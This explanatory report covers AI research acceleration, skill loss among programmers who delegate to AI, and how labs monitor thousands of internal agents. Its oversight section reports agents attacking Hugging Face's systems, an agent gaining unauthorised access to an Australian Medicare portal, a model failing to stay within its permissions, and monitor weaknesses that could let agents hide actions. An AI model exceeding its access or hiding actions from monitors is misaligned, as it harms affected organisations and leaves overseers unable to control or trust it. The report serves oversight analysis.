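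Some of that increase comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic has been growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3- to 4-fold, so the total's growth rate rises even if each company keeps growing at the same rate.

Revenue can also overstate usefulness, since customers may be paying for experiments that come to nothing. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. Demirer and colleagues found a similar gap in software, where much more code led to only slightly more releases. This is evidence that AI's measurable benefits are still small for most firms. It doesn't show that usefulness has levelled off, because that would mean the benefits had risen and then stopped rising.

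### When does AI research speed itself up?

Whether growth slows also depends on how much AI helps to improve AI. Let S be the level of software, meaning how much capability developers can get from a given amount of compute, and let E be the research effort that goes into improving it. A simple model says

proportional growth rate of S = E^a × S^(−b)

The exponent a measures how much more progress extra effort brings. It is usually below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as software gets better.

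If effort stays the same, growth slows. With b = 0.5, each doubling of S takes 41% longer than the last. Laboratories have avoided this by hiring more people and buying more chips. Now suppose AI does the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to S and the growth rate becomes

S^a × S^(−b) = S^(a − b)

If a is larger than b, growth speeds up as S rises. If b is larger, growth slows down, even with AI doing all the work. Each doubling takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before, which makes a large difference over ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement:

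| Case | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.7, b = 0.5 | 13% less time than the last | 5.8 years |
| a = b | the same time | 10 years |
| a = 0.5, b = 0.7 | 15% more time | 20 years |
| a = 0.7, b = 0.5, number of chips fixed | 8% more time | 15 years |

The last row uses the weights from Greenblatt's formula to show how scarce compute can slow progress. If labour grows with S while the number of chips stays fixed, E grows only as S^0.55. The effective value of a then drops from 0.7 to about 0.39, which is below b, so progress slows down instead of accelerating. If agents could do nothing without more chips, effort would stop growing and each doubling would take 41% longer than the one before.

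Taken literally, the first row also implies that S becomes infinite in under eight years, because each doubling takes less time than the last. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains why this is less likely than such equations suggest. A better model can speed up research only once developers have trained it and put it to work. If that always takes at least a few months, growth can be faster than exponential but can't become infinite in a finite time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the same delay, along with the strength of the feedback and the growing difficulty of further progress.

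### An attempt to measure the feedback

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to put real numbers into a model of this kind. They ask when AI progress would show "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it would speed up even if the supply of people and chips stopped growing. In their main calculation, this happens if

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

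Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. The first is about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year. The third is about 6.5, based on how ECI scores rise with training compute. So the second has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

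To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If uplift rose from 1 to the 4 that Anthropic's staff reported, each point multiplied it by 4^(1/16), a gain of about 9%. That is below the threshold, and they think an uplift of 4 is very likely an overestimate.

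The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. The 15% threshold assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold each year, but the paper also cites a tenfold estimate. If only that figure changes, the threshold drops to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. With an uplift of 2 instead of 4, the gain is about 4% per point, below both thresholds. Research effort may also be growing much faster than it was in 2024, which would raise the threshold again.

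The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. Staff guesses at Anthropic later jumped from about 6 to 12, which would mean more than 15% per point if the two models involved were fewer than five ECI points apart, but METR gave those guesses little weight. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

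An acceleration could also be short. If AI can improve only a part of training that uses half the compute, training as a whole can become at most twice as efficient, as in Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues call such a short acceleration a growth spurt. They also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code, from broad ones that matter to the wider economy, and think the narrow kind is more likely to accelerate in the near term. In that case, AI could keep getting better at improving benchmark scores while most firms notice little change.

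They also note in an appendix that many past improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs much more than small ones. If chips became scarce and training runs stopped growing, even a large number of new ideas from AI researchers might do less than the historical trend suggests.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of AI progress are hard to compare because they concern different events. In a METR pilot study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. According to thezvi, Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation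 index after METR's November report and found that AI could plausibly do nearly all of the company's research by the end of 2027.

The dates for general AI are later and further apart. In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts gave a median of 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute's standard is very demanding, since the AI must outperform a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Someone could consistently expect AI to automate most AI research by 2030 but not meet that standard until decades later.

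Recent surprises have mostly been that progress was faster than expected. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute says benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But Ord's forecast was for 2027 and later, so the events of 2026 can't count against it. If he is right, frontier models should start to gain clearly fewer than 14 ECI points a year. To detect that slowdown, researchers will need new tests that the best models can't yet solve.

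## Skills: what people stop learning and what they now need

As long as agents fail at some short tasks, someone has to check their work and know enough to spot the failures. Programmers have mostly gained that knowledge by writing code and fixing their mistakes. If agents write the code, people may stop learning what they need to know to supervise them.

### Learning a library with and without AI

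The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks in Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that lets a program do several things at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. One task was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and the other was to fetch records and handle missing ones.

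Everyone got instructions and examples. Half the programmers could also use a chat assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could see their code, and would write a complete, correct answer if asked. Both groups had up to 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as they could. Afterwards, without AI, they took a 14-question quiz on finding bugs, reading code and the ideas behind Trio. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code so that small syntax errors wouldn't affect the scores.

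The people with AI scored about 50%. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) gives 67% for those without it, though the 4.15-point gap (out of 27) in the paper implies about 65%. Either way, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). People with AI took about 23 minutes and those without it about 25, a difference that could easily be chance. This probably understates the time saved a little, since four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task and everyone with AI finished it.

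The gap was largest on the debugging questions. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how those people learned. Debugging is a bad skill to lose if a programmer's job is becoming to catch an agent's mistakes.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant. They sorted 24 of the 26 into six patterns:

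| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
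| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The twelve people in the bottom three rows averaged 69% on the quiz, about the same as those who had no AI, while the twelve in the top three rows averaged 33%. The higher-scoring group took about 23 minutes on average and the other group about 24, so learning more didn't take longer overall. Only the four people who delegated everything from the start were clearly quicker.

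These groups are very small, and people chose their own way of working. Better programmers may ask better questions, in which case telling the delegators to ask for explanations would not have raised their scores to 68%. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different ways of using AI.

### What an hour can't show

The quiz came minutes after the tasks, so nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted a month, or whether the AI users would have caught up the first time they had to fix a real bug in Trio. The trial also measured what people failed to learn, not whether they lost existing skills.

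The study also provides little evidence about beginners. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years and only four for three years or less, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. The group without AI did better at every level of experience, which suggests that even experienced people learn less about a new tool when AI does the work.

Anthropic expects agents to have a larger effect on skills than chat assistants, which are weaker tools. A study of 54 students by Balepur and colleagues offers some support for this. Students who built a website with a coding agent did substantially worse on questions about their own code than students who used a chatbot.

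*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) cites that study and reports the nearest thing to a replication of it. The 35 participants wrote one small piece of Java by hand and another with a chatbot. An experimenter then planted errors in both, such as a number off by one or a reversed condition, for the participants to find. This task is closer to supervision than a quiz is, because it tests whether people notice a fault in code that an AI wrote for them.

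On average, participants found 11% more errors in code they had written themselves than in generated code, and finished 20% faster. These averages are rough because the study had few participants and used short programs. Oertel and colleagues found a clearer drop in comprehension among participants who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task. Only 36% of participants said they understood their own code better than the generated code, so some of the others may not have noticed a difference.

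Results from other small studies differ. In one with 21 developers, Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI, though people who let the AI direct the work struggled when they later had to work without it. In another, 15 developers did better work with GitHub Copilot but didn't understand the code any better, except for those who frequently checked its output. The results mostly suggest that how people use the tool matters, but the participants chose how to use it.

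Expecting to need the knowledge later might help people retain it. Oertel and colleagues cite three experiments, with 172 people in each, in which people who handed part of a memory task to a tool did worse on a surprise memory test. The harm almost disappeared when people knew the test was coming. But Shen and Tamkin's participants knew about their quiz, and the gap still appeared, perhaps because they were in a hurry.

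Longer trials would be hard to run because some people won't work without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. The researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform and record screens. METR had similar trouble finding developers willing to give up AI for some of their tasks. A trial of skills would have to last for months.

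### The supervision problem

People maintain the skills they need to check an agent's work by doing that kind of work themselves, so the more they delegate, the less they practice those skills.

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), a study of the company's own staff, describes a "paradox of supervision", in which supervising AI takes skills that people may lose by relying on it. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. One interviewee worried less about losing the ability to write code than about losing the ability to use AI safely. Another said that people who hunt for a bug by hand read a lot of irrelevant code and learn how the system works in the process, which they miss when Claude finds the bug straight away.

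A security engineer described a solution Claude had proposed as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior engineer might suggest. Only a person with experience would have seen the problem.

Several of their colleagues are unconcerned. One said that trying out ideas faster had sped up their learning. Another agreed that their skills were fading but thought they could recover them, and said "I just don't need them anymore". A third thought that "getting rusty" was the wrong way to look at it, because coding would never go back to the way it was.

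The survey can't settle this because it collected opinions and didn't test anyone's skill. The answers weren't anonymous, and people with strong views about Claude may have been more likely to respond. The survey also dates from a time when most staff said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so staff have much less coding left to practise on.

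The best argument against worrying about lost skills is that programmers have given up skills before. Most no longer manage memory by hand or write instructions for a particular chip, because newer programming languages do it for them, and few people think software is worse for it. But programmers rarely need to check what a compiler produces, whereas OpenAI's agents still fail to finish most longer tasks without help. If agents become as dependable as compilers, the skill of checking them will matter much less. The problem arises before then, while agents do most of the work that used to give programmers practice but still need to be checked. Software development seems to be at that stage now.

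It also matters whether someone is losing a skill or never had it. A programmer with twenty years' experience can probably relearn what has faded. One senior engineer at Anthropic said they could judge Claude's answers because they had learned "the hard way", and that someone early in their career would need a lot of deliberate effort to develop the same ability. Some staff make that effort, and occasionally do tasks by hand that they know Claude could do.

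Beginners also learn from colleagues, and this is changing too. Staff told Anthropic that they now take their questions to Claude first, and one estimated that 80% to 90% of theirs go to it. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues asked for help less often, but thought the juniors got better answers and learned faster. That may well be true for questions a beginner knows to ask. But reviewers can also point out things a beginner didn't know were problems, and at the company that set out to double its output, human reviewers now comment on a much smaller share of changes.

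### Which skills gain value

People who manage agents tend to name the same skills as increasingly important. The evidence for each is uneven, and much of it comes from the projects described earlier:

| Skill | Measured | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying a task | Wen and colleagues' agents scored higher when people gave each one a different direction | OpenAI's product team blames its slow start on having specified too little |
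| Designing tests | Chen and colleagues' agents found methods that generalised when they had several benchmarks to improve, but not with only one | Anthropic expects the design of evaluations to become a bottleneck |
| Judging results | Shen and Tamkin's AI users fell furthest behind on debugging | OpenAI's researchers think they still judge code and data better than AI does |
| Research taste | In Anthropic's test, the judge rarely preferred Claude's next step to a researcher's strong one | Anthropic's staff say they keep design and "taste" for themselves |

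The middle column shows at most that these skills matter or that AI use can weaken them. It doesn't show that they have become more valuable, meaning that employers pay more for them or that results depend on them more than before. The closest thing to evidence of that comes from American payroll data. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of experienced workers has grown faster in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. But its measure of tacit knowledge includes mechanical skills and resolving conflicts, so it covers far more than an engineer's judgment.

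These skills may not stay with people for long. Between February and August 2025, design and planning grew from 1% to 10% of the tasks that Anthropic's staff gave to Claude Code, even though many said they kept such work for themselves. Staff called the boundary between what they delegate and what they keep a "moving target". People also disagree over whether organising agents will remain a human skill.

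Most people who are good at judging results or choosing experiments spent years running experiments and fixing their own mistakes. It's an open question whether a beginner can learn these skills by supervising agents from the start.

### Are companies hiring fewer beginners?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used monthly payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American workers to compare employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations where AI could do the largest share of the work, and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

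The employment gap among young workers in jobs exposed to AI has widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. More experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among the young comes from reduced hiring, since they were no more likely to leave exposed jobs than before. Employment fell mostly in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. The pattern looks much the same when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, so it isn't limited to programmers.

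They are careful not to claim that AI caused it. Their own checks give several reasons for doubt:

- Exposed jobs tend to require a degree. When they compare the most and least exposed fifths of occupations and allow for education, the gap drops from about 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample it drops from 19 to 6, which could be chance.
- The most exposed occupations boomed early in the pandemic and were already falling back before ChatGPT. By late 2022 they had returned to their earlier position relative to other jobs, so this explains the start of the decline better than the last three years of it.
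- A large Census Bureau survey shows almost no gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed fifth fell behind the least exposed by 2 percentage points, with an interval that includes zero. The payroll data give 13 points for the same period.

The survey is the most serious of these, because the payroll data overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. Young people those firms didn't hire may have found similar work elsewhere, for example at start-ups. But the two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. So the gap in office work is real, but the national figure may be much smaller than 19%.

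Education is harder to interpret. Pandemic schooling may have left graduates less well prepared, an effect unrelated to AI. Or AI may be best at what universities teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without this control as a range.

Lambert and Schindler offer a different explanation based on remote work. New employees are harder to train when their colleagues are at home, so firms with many remote jobs may prefer experienced people. In their data, from online professional profiles and job advertisements, much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring disappears once they account for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's measure to the payroll records, the gap shrank only from 18 points to 15. The two teams also define "junior" differently, one by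 the seniority of the role and the other by age. Many remote jobs are also exposed to AI, so neither analysis can separate the causes cleanly.

Hiring of young people into office jobs exposed to AI has probably weakened, and AI is a plausible but unproven cause. The supply of future supervisors depends more on how many people get to learn the job than on why hiring fell. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, since bringing people back to the office would do little if AI had taken over the work that beginners used to do.

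### From fewer beginners to fewer supervisors

Companies used to hire beginners partly to do simple, easily checked work, and the beginners learned by doing it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be taking over this work. If so, a new graduate costs as much to train as before but produces less that the company needs. Each firm would then rather hire experienced people trained elsewhere, but if every firm does this, the industry will run short of them.

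A shortage caused only by lower hiring would build up slowly. Suppose it takes ten years to become a competent supervisor, and supervisors then work for thirty. If every new group of beginners is 19% smaller from now on, the number of supervisors stays the same for the first ten years. It is about 6% lower after twenty years and the full 19% lower after forty. If Todd's extrapolation is right and AI could do nearly all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027, the company might need far fewer supervisors long before then. The shortage is a much more realistic concern if progress slows in the way Ord expects.

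The skills beginners learn may matter sooner than the number of beginners. A junior programmer who works through agents supervises them from the first week, and one who can't tell when an agent is wrong is already a weak supervisor.

A large company could test this by randomly choosing some of its new programmers to do part of their work by hand for a year, or to explain each change before they merge it. It could then give everyone the same agent-written code with planted errors, as Oertel and colleagues did, and count how many each group finds. If those who had only supervised agents did equally well, the case for learning by hand would be much weaker. Comparing people hired in 2026 with people hired in 2021 would be less reliable, because a company that hires fewer beginners may also be choosing better ones.

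Pay would be a later sign of a shortage, since employers should have to offer good supervisors more if they became scarce. So far, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base pay between exposed and less exposed jobs at any age. Their data leave out bonuses and shares, a large part of senior engineers' pay. A shortage that takes ten years to begin also wouldn't show up in wages yet.

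## Oversight: what people see when thousands of agents work

To catch a bad decision, a supervisor has to see it and have the skill to recognise it as bad. When tens of thousands of agents are working at once, she usually won't see it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which introduced the company's automation index, includes figures on how Anthropic tries to deal with this.

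### Fifty cases a week

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint. They made over a billion decisions that month, roughly one per agent every 80 seconds. Spending ten seconds checking each decision would take about 17,000 full-time staff.

Anthropic therefore uses automated monitors. An online monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, or about 21,000 in the month. An offline monitor later reviews transcripts of what agents did, partly to catch problems that develop slowly or involve several agents. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to people.

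People see about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. Business Today reports that the offline monitor flags one or two transcripts per 1,000, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million transcripts. People therefore see about one in every one to two million transcripts overall.

These figures cover only what the monitors pass on. Staff also look at the work of the agents they run themselves, though mostly at the results rather than every step.

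The transcripts also seem short. If the weekly total comes from the same 30,000 agents, the average transcript covers three to six minutes of work. A long job would then span many transcripts, and a reviewer might need to read several to tell whether one odd step was part of something larger.

At an hour each, 50 cases a week would take little more than one person's working week. It matters more whether 50 is simply the most that Anthropic's reviewers can handle. If so, the number will stay at 50 even in a week with 500 serious cases.

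### What the figures leave out

Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists the three variables that Anthropic uses to judge its monitoring: coverage (the share of agents' actions that the monitors check), latency (how long a check takes) and escalation rate (how often a monitor passes a case on). Anthropic's coverage is 100%, and its latency is a few seconds for the online monitor. These figures look strong, but they don't measure how well the monitors recognise problems.

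None of the three variables counts those failures. Suppose agents produce 50 million transcripts in a week, and 5,000 of them contain a serious problem. One monitor catches 4,500 of these and another catches 500. If both flag 100,000 transcripts and send 50 to people, their published figures would be identical, even though the second missed nine times as many problems.

The low rate of blocked actions could mean that individual agents rarely misbehave, as Anthropic says, or that the monitor misses a lot. The rate also doesn't show how many of the 21,000 blocked actions were harmless. According to Infobae, Anthropic also cautions that a single decision could have larger consequences as automation increases.

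Having people read unflagged transcripts at random is a poor way to find rare problems that monitoring missed. If one unflagged transcript in 10,000 contained something serious, a person who read 50 a week would find one about every four years. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends a better test, in which companies run synthetic attack transcripts through the monitoring system and publish how many reach a person, how many that person escalates, and how long detection takes.

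OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged. This is only partial evidence that the monitor works, because it could still miss subtle problems that employees may not notice either.

### How long people took to notice

In Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, Thomas Cao, who teaches technology policy at Tufts University, suggests measuring oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it is. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show how long this can take.

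From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began and four days after Hugging Face made it public. An agent working at the average pace of Anthropic's agents makes nearly 10,000 decisions in nine days.

The other incident took much longer to come to light. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent gained access. OpenAI already knew for between 10 and 40 of those days, so better monitoring could have removed only part of the delay.

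Two cases are too few to establish a typical detection time, and they probably make detection look faster than it is, because undetected incidents aren't counted. OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' past activity since July. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

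However, both incidents happened before OpenAI strengthened its monitoring. OpenAI may have responded faster to a later incident, in which a research model gained limited internet access, but reports disagree about when it happened. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September. The Press Trust of India gives 20 September, the day the resulting pause seems to have begun. If NDTV is right, OpenAI took 18 days to pause, but it seems more likely that NDTV left the zero off "20".

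### What people stopped, and what it cost

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Some other work resumed sooner under stronger controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning.

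The September pause was broader, covering training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models. It ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI now bars internet access during frontier model training.

During that pause, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the series was delayed only briefly.

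OpenAI has published data on the effect of one of its restrictions. From 7 August, researchers could run Astra only in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%. The amount going to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models' share of the total fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total fell by only 2%.

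The restriction worked in that researchers used much less compute on the model that worried OpenAI, but it did very little to slow AI development because they found other uses for the chips. The July shutdown did cut training compute sharply for a time. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, seems to accept that such decisions by one company aren't enough. In an essay published by OpenAI, he says the company will hold back further scaling on its own when necessary, but that "broader interventions are required".

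Monitoring also has a running cost, because the monitors are often AI models. In *Announcing Watcher Live*, Apollo Research estimates that its monitor adds 3% to 5% to the cost of running agents, and that a cheaper setting catches about 88% of severe failures in a test. If the vendor's figures are roughly right, a year of monitoring costs about as much as a two-week pause, which is 4% of a year.

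### Are the reviewers rubber stamps?

Cao mainly worries that engineers will become "rubber stamps" because they can't check agents' work in time. Something like this may already be happening in ordinary code review, as at the company where reviewers came to approve twice as many changes without comment. The people who review Anthropic's 50 cases have time to read each one carefully, but an automated system selects which cases they see.

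The usual reply is that automated checks catch what people miss. OpenAI's preparations for resuming training support this. It had teams of agents look for ways out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws and found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting it.

But monitors can have gaps. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses when they reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes. A figure such as "100% coverage" can't show this kind of gap, because the company may count only the actions it knows about.

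How many problems a company catches also depends on how it combines people and monitors. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of serious problems, a person catches 50%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If both check everything, together they catch 95%. If the person sees only what the monitor flags, and the company acts only when the person agrees, they catch 45%, half of what the monitor would catch alone. In that arrangement, the person can usefully weed out false alarms but can't make up for what the monitor missed.

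At Anthropic's scale, people can't check everything, so the realistic choice is which kind of automated filter to use. The reply to Cao is therefore right that automated checks are needed, but his worry remains because someone still has to find out how often they fail.

### Outsiders inside the laboratories

People outside the companies could help with that. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "embedded" evaluators with employee-like access. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

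Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun work with METR, an outside evaluator. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may challenge these in public without revealing the redacted content. This work is separate from METR's heavily redacted November assessment.

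The terms may have improved during the negotiations. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, but a person familiar with the talks later said Anthropic had become more open.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table also includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that works with Anthropic under tighter rules than METR does.

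| Evaluator | Where | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Publishes without approval, subject to redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment and controls | Six people for four months, free to explain the limits of their access |
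| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on the largest reinforcement learning run | Two separate assessments |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats an evaluator's right to explain its own limits as essential. That seems sensible, because if an evaluator doesn't report a problem, that means little unless readers know whether the evaluator could have found it.

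Critics say OpenAI's scheme is much narrower than what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If someone OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to others and that the field has no standards for this work yet. It says it expects to give evaluators more access over time.

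The rule about conversations is the most worrying one. Employees who think the company is hiding something are the people an evaluator most needs to hear from, and they have good reason not to want OpenAI to know about it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but concludes that the scheme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. (Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

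Anthropic's arrangement has limits too. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners. With 30,000 agents at work, each of the six METR employees would have to watch 5,000.

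But the evaluators could run synthetic attacks through the monitoring system and publish the share it misses, instead of watching the agents themselves. Six people could probably do this. A harder problem is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. An organisation that wants to keep its access may hesitate to publish something damaging, even if nobody can veto publication.

### Which checks are binding?

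Both companies agreed to embedded evaluators voluntarily. On 29 September, they and four other technology companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as a pledge to work with external auditors or evaluators. The accord is not legally binding either. Its main effect so far may have been to give OpenAI a promise that is easier to keep than Altman's. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI citing the accord, and Mowshowitz thinks the new scheme plausibly satisfies it.

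Public reporting of automation is voluntary too, but it has grown since September. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, and OpenAI has released a second report on how its researchers use agents. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that OpenAI will also regularly publish accounts of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, starting with six. OpenAI wants a law that requires companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Without one, each company can choose its own methods and stop publishing when its results look bad.

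The laws that bind these companies rely mostly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. They must disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. The accompanying code of practice calls for outside evaluation in many cases, but signing it is voluntary.

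In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI, claiming that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case goes ahead, it could reveal internal records that the company would not publish by choice.

Reporting rules can shorten only part of the delay between an incident and its disclosure. New York's law requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it. OpenAI waited 10 to 40 days after it discovered the Medicare access, and a similar rule in Australia would have cut that wait to three days. It would not have shortened the six weeks or more before the discovery, when nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to report.
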